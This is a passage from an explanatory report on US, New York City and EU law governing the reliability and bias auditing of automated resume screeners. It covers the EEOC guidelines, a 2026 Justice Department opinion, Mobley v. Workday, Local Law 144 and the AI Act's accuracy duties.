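The most detailed official standards are in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted them jointly with three other federal bodies. If an employer defends a selection method on the ground that it represents the content of the job, the guidelines say that its reliability "should be a matter of concern" and that the employer should estimate it statistically whenever feasible.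 They also warn that evidence good enough to justify a pass/fail test may not justify using the same test to rank people. They set no minimum correlation with job performance, but they count close resemblance to the actual work in a test's favor, so the insurer could defend its damaged table more easily than a general aptitude test.

But an employer needs a validity study only if its method has an adverse impact, meaning that it selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than others. A tool that scored resumes at random would, on average, select every group at the same rate, so an employer using it would not have to show that its scores were reliable or valid.

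On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the government, concluded that the guidelines' validation rules are unlawful and unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office argues that the rules burden employers and push them toward decisions based on race. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares scores with job performance, including one on statistical adjustments for imperfect reliability.

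The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that selection methods are related to the job. In its view, only "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness" can make an employer liable for unequal effects. This meaning of "arbitrary" is much narrower than the one that matters near a cutoff. A screener with a reliability of 0.5 would rank many closely matched applicants by chance, but its scores would still be plausibly related to the job.

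The opinion is not law. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that employers can still face such claims. But the government has begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, removed its references to the guidelines but kept its requirement that hiring practices be job-related. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review.

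Rescinding them would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute they interpret. If a hiring practice has unequal effects on a protected group, the employer still has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, because neither was significantly related to job performance. Robin could use this reasoning against a degree filter, but only with evidence that the filter disproportionately excludes a protected group.

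### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent American lawsuit over automated screening also concerns groups. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruiting software to employers, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. One early question was whether the law applies to a vendor that makes no hiring decisions itself. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

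On May 16, 2025, the court allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this step is low. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over unequal effects, a view two federal appeals courts share. The law firm Duane Morris says a June 2026 decision on Workday's motion to dismiss did not rule on whether the tools discriminate.

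Neither the Justice Department's opinion nor the EEOC's guidelines cover age claims, so Mobley's central claim depends on a different statute. Even a complete victory for Mobley would not establish that a vendor must avoid noisy scores if the noise affects old and young applicants alike.

### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces its decisions. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The required calculation only compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, and does not test whether higher-scoring candidates are better or whether a resume gets the same score twice. Castleman and colleagues nevertheless cite the law as one that requires audits of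 validity as well as fairness.

The audit can also miss differences in noise between groups. For tools that give scores, the city's rules call for comparing the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the earlier example of two groups with equal fit, the group with noisier scores passed a high raw cutoff about twice as often as the other. But half of each group scores above the median, so the audit would show no difference between them, even if the law covered the noisier group.

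The European Union's AI Act comes closer to imposing a duty of reliability. It classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy level in the instructions for use. These duties apply even if a tool selects every group at the same rate.

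The Act does not define accuracy for a resume screener, so a vendor might simply declare how often its tool agrees with past recruiters. The Act also sets no threshold for the evidence behind an individual recommendation, as Alsayed notes about interviews. Article 15 does not name a test such as rescoring reworded resumes, although a tool that fails one badly is hard to call consistent.

Under the Act's original schedule, these duties would begin for hiring systems on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Whether the duties already bind a vendor depends on the outcome of that proposal.
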